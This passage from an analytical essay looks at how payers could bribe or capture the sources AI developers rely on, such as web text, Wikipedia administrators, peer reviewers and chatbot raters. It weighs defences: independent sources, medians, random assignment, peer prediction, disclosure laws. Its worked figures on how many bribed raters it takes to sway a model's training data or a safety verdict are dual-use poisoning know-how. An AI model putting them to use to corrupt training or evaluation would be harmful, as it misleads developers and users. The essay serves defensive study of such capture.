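Software that scans accounts or text did not expose any of these five. Wikipedia banned the accounts behind many of the Portland edits, but it took former employees to explain the firm's part.

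The times in the table are probably much shorter than the typical lifetime of such an operation, because the table can't include operations that are still secret. Suppose 100 operations began five years ago, and each one still hidden has a 10% chance of exposure every year. By now about 41 would be public, after an average of 2.8 years, and about 59 would still be hidden. Someone who studied only the public ones would conclude that such operations last about three years, when the true average is ten.

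The real gap could be wider, because some operations are much easier to expose than others. At least six employees involved in Portland's work later talked, whereas a solvent maker who paid one toxicologist would have a single accomplice, and she would ruin her reputation by talking.

Investigators can avoid part of this problem by looking for offers to buy or sell content, as He and colleagues did in the Facebook groups and the French volunteers did by posing as customers. This lets them find buyers and sellers whom no platform has caught. But they will miss deals that were never advertised, such as when a payer already knows which toxicologist to approach.

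## What makes a set of sources hard to capture

Because investigators miss many secret deals, it helps to arrange sources so that a deal costs more or achieves less. The AI developer controls some of these arrangements, such as which sources to use and how to combine raters' judgements. Others depend on lawmakers, or on organisations that protect people from threats.

### Independent sources

In Besley and Prat's model, more outlets protect the press only because the payer has to deal with each one separately. If ten news sites reprint one agency's reports, a payer who captures the agency captures all ten. Suppose a payer has a 20% chance of capturing any one source. The chance of capturing all ten sites is about one in ten million if they are independent, but still 20% if they all copy one agency.

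Most sources are neither fully independent nor fully dependent on each other. Two trade journals may employ different reporters but depend on the same advertiser. Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the sources' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same errors. Averaging *n* equally reliable sources reduces error as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten sources are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and even a million are equivalent to no more than 2. Adding one unrelated source to those ten would therefore help more than adding any number of similar ones.

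Peru's Channel N shows the value of a source with separate interests. It could broadcast the bribery tape because its owner, unlike the other channels' owners, didn't depend on Montesinos for money. Counting websites can easily mislead, since most copies of Chinese state-scripted articles in CulturaX came from sites that were not known government or news sites.

Checking who owns, funds and copies whom takes a lot of work. Filters that remove near-duplicates catch reprints but not rewritten versions. A stricter filter that merged all pages making the same claim would also merge the work of two reporters who had confirmed it separately, discarding the best evidence that the claim is true.

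### Averages and medians

Suppose eleven raters score how dangerous a chatbot's advice is, from 0 to 100, and all of them honestly say 5. A briber then pays some of them to say 100.

| Raters bought | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 13.6 | 5 |
| 3 | 30.9 | 5 |
| 5 | 48.2 | 5 |
| 6 | 56.8 | 100 |

Bribing one of the eleven raters moves the mean by more than eight points, but the median, the sixth score in order, doesn't move until the briber has bought six raters.

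The median is less robust when honest raters disagree. If eleven raters give the scores 1 through 11, one each, the median is 6. Bribing the two lowest scorers to say 100 raises it to 8.

Using the median can also mean ignoring people who are right. Suppose three of the eleven raters are toxicologists who see that the advice could damage someone's kidneys and score it 90, while the others score it 5. The mean is 28.2, which might make a developer look again, but the median is still 5. A compromise is to drop the two highest and two lowest scores and average the rest. That gives 17.1 with the three toxicologists, but 18.6 if they are replaced by three bribed raters who score it 100. The scores alone can't show whether three dissenters are experts or have taken bribes, so somebody has to ask them for their reasons.

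The median method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose takes the median of raters' preferences separately for each quality of an answer, such as brevity or caution. Its guarantee assumes that the developer can produce any mix of these qualities and that every rater has judged a wide enough variety of answers. A rater who has made only a few comparisons would therefore weaken the protection.

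### Secrecy and random assignment

A briber has to find the person who will make a judgement and then check that she did what she was paid for. Large computer science conferences have tried to prevent both. Their reviewers *bid* on the papers they want to review, and software assigns papers based on the bids and each reviewer's expertise.

Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, describe public posts in which reviewers invite strangers to bid on each other's papers and exchange high scores as favours. They use a mathematical model to show why such a deal should collapse. A reviewer assigned her partner's paper gains nothing by praising it, because her own score depends on her partner's separate decision. If both reviewers expect this, neither has a reason to begin the exchange.

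According to Xing and Brian, the deals hold because partners can punish cheating. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, deadlines recur every few months, and the group remembers who kept their promises. With random assignment, the group can't tell whom to punish, because bids are private and a partner who never bid looks the same as one who bid and wasn't chosen.

*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020) introduced the method, which limits the chance that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper. The conference software OpenReview has offered it since 2021, and the AAAI conference used it in 2022 and 2023, according to *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023). The argument that it reduces collusion rests on theory and simulation, since adoption alone doesn't show that it worked. The drawback is that papers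 go to less suitable reviewers, and Xing and Brian cite a measured loss of 5–15% in match quality.

The evidence that secrecy protects sources is more direct, because it comes from a conference where anonymity suddenly failed. On November 27, 2025, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, learned that a bug in OpenReview was exposing the names of authors and reviewers. OpenReview fixed it about an hour later, but details of 10,000 submissions were already circulating. ICLR says it immediately began receiving reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, and that reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. The timing strongly suggests that anonymity had been protecting reviewers.

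Keeping names secret costs money. ICML, another machine-learning conference, doubled its donation to OpenReview to pay for more staff and better security audits. Secrecy can also hide cheats. Investigators have found that researchers used 94 fake identities, posing as reviewers and senior reviewers at AI conferences, to get favourable reviews of their own papers.

Developers could also assign chatbot answers to raters at random. Suppose three raters judge each answer and the majority decides. A briber who knows which three will judge an answer needs to bribe only two. If the software picks them at random from a pool of 29, the size of the Cheems team, a briber who has bribed three people controls the majority on about 2% of answers. With a pool of 6,400, the briber would have to bribe about 600 people to control a similar share.

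Assigning raters at random protects single decisions, such as whether one model is safe to release. It protects training data less, because a bribed rater can still reverse every comparison about solvents that she is assigned. Random assignment spreads her dishonest ratings over more items, but all of them still go into the data.

### Paying for truthful reports

Developers could also pay raters more for honest answers, but they often don't know which answers are honest. *Peer prediction*, which Miller and co-authors introduced in 2005, pays each rater according to how well her report predicts another rater's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarises their finding that honesty is each rater's best choice if all raters share the same initial beliefs and the others are honest, even if nobody learns the truth.

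In an invented example, half of a chatbot's answers are correct, and each rater independently judges an answer correctly 80% of the time. A rater who thinks an answer is wrong can work out that a second rater has a 68% chance of agreeing. The scheme therefore treats a report of "wrong" as a forecast of a 68% chance that the other rater will also say "wrong", and treats "correct" the same way. It pays $1 minus the square of the forecast's error. The table shows the average payment to a rater who thinks the answer is wrong.

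| Her report | Other raters are honest | Other raters always say "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" (honest) | $0.78 | $0.54 |
| "Correct" (dishonest) | $0.65 | $0.90 |

A rater with honest colleagues loses 13 cents by lying. If everyone always says "correct", she earns 90 cents per answer without reading anything, which is more than honest raters earn.

A briber can create this second situation by telling many raters what to say. In this example, once about 26% of the raters always say "correct", an unbribed rater who knows this also earns more by saying "correct". The scheme makes the first few bribes more expensive, but past that threshold it pays other raters to join in.

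Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a partial remedy in 2013, which subtracts raters' agreement on unrelated items from their scores. Raters who always say "correct" then gain nothing. Raters can still cheat by all following the same irrelevant rule, such as saying "correct" whenever the answer has an even number of words.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to train and test language models. It shows that the method resists deception without a stronger model as judge. But its theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, and it leaves collusion mostly to later research. Like the median, peer prediction also works poorly when one source knows something the others don't. A toxicologist who notices a danger that her colleagues can't see earns more by reporting what they are likely to say.

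### Disclosure rules

Lawmakers and websites have tried to bring payments into the open or ban them.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia's terms of use, since 2014 | Paid editors must name their employer, client and relevant affiliations | Payment for text on other sites |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act, 1938 | Agents doing political or publicity work for foreign interests must register, file contracts and label their material | Domestic payers |
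| US Federal Trade Commission rule on fake reviews, 2024 | Businesses may not buy fake reviews or make payment depend on a review being positive or negative | News, research and ratings of chatbot answers |
| European Media Freedom Act, state advertising rules, since August 2025 | Public bodies must use fair, published criteria and report each year which outlets they paid | Private advertisers |

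Not everyone follows Wikipedia's disclosure rule. Portland's middlemen and the firms that French volunteers caught were all selling undisclosed edits after it took effect. The rule still helps because volunteers can ban an account for hiding a client without proving that its edits were false.

The foreign-agent law has produced better evidence, including the contracts that Clock Tower X and Piro filed. But a 2016 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general found that agents often filed late. In February 2025 the department limited criminal charges under the law to cases resembling traditional espionage, so agents who want to stay hidden now face less risk of prosecution.

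Fake reviews were already illegal in the United States as a deceptive practice when He and colleagues found sellers openly buying them on Facebook. The 2024 rule made it easier to fine these sellers, but the researchers collected their data before the rule, so it can't show whether the fines work.

The European rules address the kind of favouritism that Szeidl and Szucs found in Hungary. The Hungarian government asked the EU's highest court in 2024 to annul the Act. The rules have applied for only 16 months, which is too short a time to judge their effect on coverage. Honest reporting of the payments would let researchers repeat the Hungarian comparison in other countries. But a minister could avoid the rules by asking a friendly company to buy the advertisements instead.

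### Protecting people who receive threats

Disclosure rules don't help an editor who fears losing her job or going to prison. In early 2025, after the Heritage Foundation's plan to identify editors became public, the Wikimedia Foundation told volunteers how it meant to protect them. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Prepares for 'Increase in Threats' to US Editors* describes several measures:

- The foundation will in some cases pay for the legal defence of editors who contributed in good faith.
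- People who edit without logging in will get a temporary username, so the public no longer sees their IP address.
- The foundation deletes or anonymises the IP addresses linked to edits after 90 days.
- In some languages, editors can use a second account for controversial articles if they register it with administrators.

Deleting data protects editors even from lawful demands, because the foundation can't hand over data it no longer has. It received 26 formal requests for user information in the first half of 2024 and provided information in two cases.

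Money for lawyers is less useful where the courts serve the government. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that repressive governments have sent volunteer editors to penal colonies, and that the foundation is expanding its human rights team. According to Meduza's *Wikipedia editors in Russia could face prosecution* (2026), Russian prosecutors warned in November 2026 that they might declare the foundation's activities "undesirable", which could expose editors in Russia to prosecution. Some editors might stop writing even if nobody could identify them.

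The same anonymity protects paid editors. It hides the IP addresses that sometimes reveal that a ministry or a PR firm has edited its own page, and after 90 days the technical evidence linking a network of accounts is gone too. The registered second account is a reasonable compromise, because the public can't identify the editor but an administrator can still check that she isn't posing as several people.

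That compromise depends on the administrators. In 2021 the foundation banned seven users in mainland China. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) describes the reason as infiltration and quotes a warning that attackers could extort or persecute publicly identifiable people who have access to editors' personal information. Threatening one person with that access may be enough to get the names of many editors.

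### How a small group held Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. Between 2017 and 2020, its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist wartime regime, called it a "collection and labor camp". The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes a Wikimedia report that describes the group as friends, "ideological sympathisers, and political allies". Their motive seems to have been political, and there is no evidence that an outsider paid them. But the case shows that a payer would have to buy only a few people to control a source like this one.

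*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) compares the Croatian Wikipedia with the Serbian edition, which had a similar number of readers and also attracted nationalists. The comparison draws on 15 interviews with Wikipedia editors, administrators and staff.

One of the Serbian edition's founders recalled giving administrator rights, in its early days, to anyone who stayed and edited for a month. The edition also had rules for removing administrators, and only people with established accounts could vote on them. On the Croatian edition, one man was for a time almost the only active user who could appoint administrators. Another leader placed friends in key posts. Two of these friends had access to private data on users' accounts, and one later fabricated such data to defend himself. The group blocked critics, and many other editors left.

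The interviewees also thought that political disagreement had helped the Serbian edition, which one of them described as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers. Kharazian and colleagues cite research that found politically mixed teams wrote better Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science than like-minded teams did.

Later events weaken the comparison. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reported that the Wikimedia Foundation banned six prominent Serbian Wikipedia editors in March 2026 without publishing its reasons. Serbian magazines had complained of nationalist and pro-government bias. An anonymous editor said the six didn't appear to be a coordinated group and included both supporters and opponents of the government. Open leadership may stop one group from taking over and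 still leave bias in articles.

Outsiders could intervene on Croatian Wikipedia because its administrators didn't control the whole system. Anyone could read the edit histories and compare an article with its versions in other languages, and speakers of Serbian and Bosnian could understand the Croatian text. The local administrators were also subject to Wikipedia's shared principles and to a global process through which volunteers from other editions could ban a user everywhere. Volunteers used this process in November 2020 to ban the group's leader, and many of the other administrators lost their positions.

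Wikipedia was slow to deal with the problems in its Croatian edition. Editors had complained since about 2007, and newspapers had reported the problems since 2010 (Smallbones, 2021, *Croatian Wikipedia*). Each edition largely governs itself, and the global complaints process failed for years. The foundation's 2021 report called this a significant weakness. It recommended that the related editions choose their administrators together and warned that the banned group might return under new names.

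Editors who had left began to return and rewrite articles. One told Kharazian and colleagues, "You can actually work now on Croatian Wikipedia." A new administrator said that repairing the damage and fighting vandalism left little time for writing rules, and a policy on blocking users was still a proposal in October 2022.

### Capturing whoever selects the sources

If an AI developer tries to avoid captured sources by using only a short list of trusted ones, a payer could target whoever writes the list. That person could remove a subject from a model altogether, which is more power than Wikipedia's administrators have, since they decide only who may edit one site.

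A short list of sources changes the price of capture even if its authors are honest. Inserting a falsehood becomes more expensive because the payer has to corrupt a respected publication instead of a cheap blog. But suppression may become cheaper. If 40 sites report a product defect and the list includes five of them, the payer has to silence five sites instead of 40.

The public trust that Chan and colleagues proposed is an extreme case because it would control commercial developers' access to both web text and human ratings. If developers had no other supplier, a corrupt majority on its board could remove a subject from every new commercial model. Chan and colleagues want its trustees to have varied perspectives and the trust to report regularly to the legislature, and they would allow other trusts alongside it.

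The objection is strongest when one body selects sources in secret. When Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations collapsed, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had improved its ranking, had a commercial dispute or given in to a complaint. Wikipedia editors, by contrast, discussed in public whether the Anti-Defamation League was a reliable source, and critics could read and dispute their reasons. A secret payment might still have influenced that discussion, but the result would have been public. However, anyone can also see which editors to threaten, so giving reasons in public works best when editors can remain anonymous.

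Crawlers, filters and search rankings already determine which sources reach a model, so developers can't avoid selection, but they can avoid all relying on the same selector. If five developers make and publish their own lists, a payer has to corrupt all five to remove a source everywhere, and anyone can spot a source that only one developer excludes. If all five instead buy their ratings of news sites from one company, the payer has to corrupt only that company, and comparing the five lists won't reveal the exclusion.
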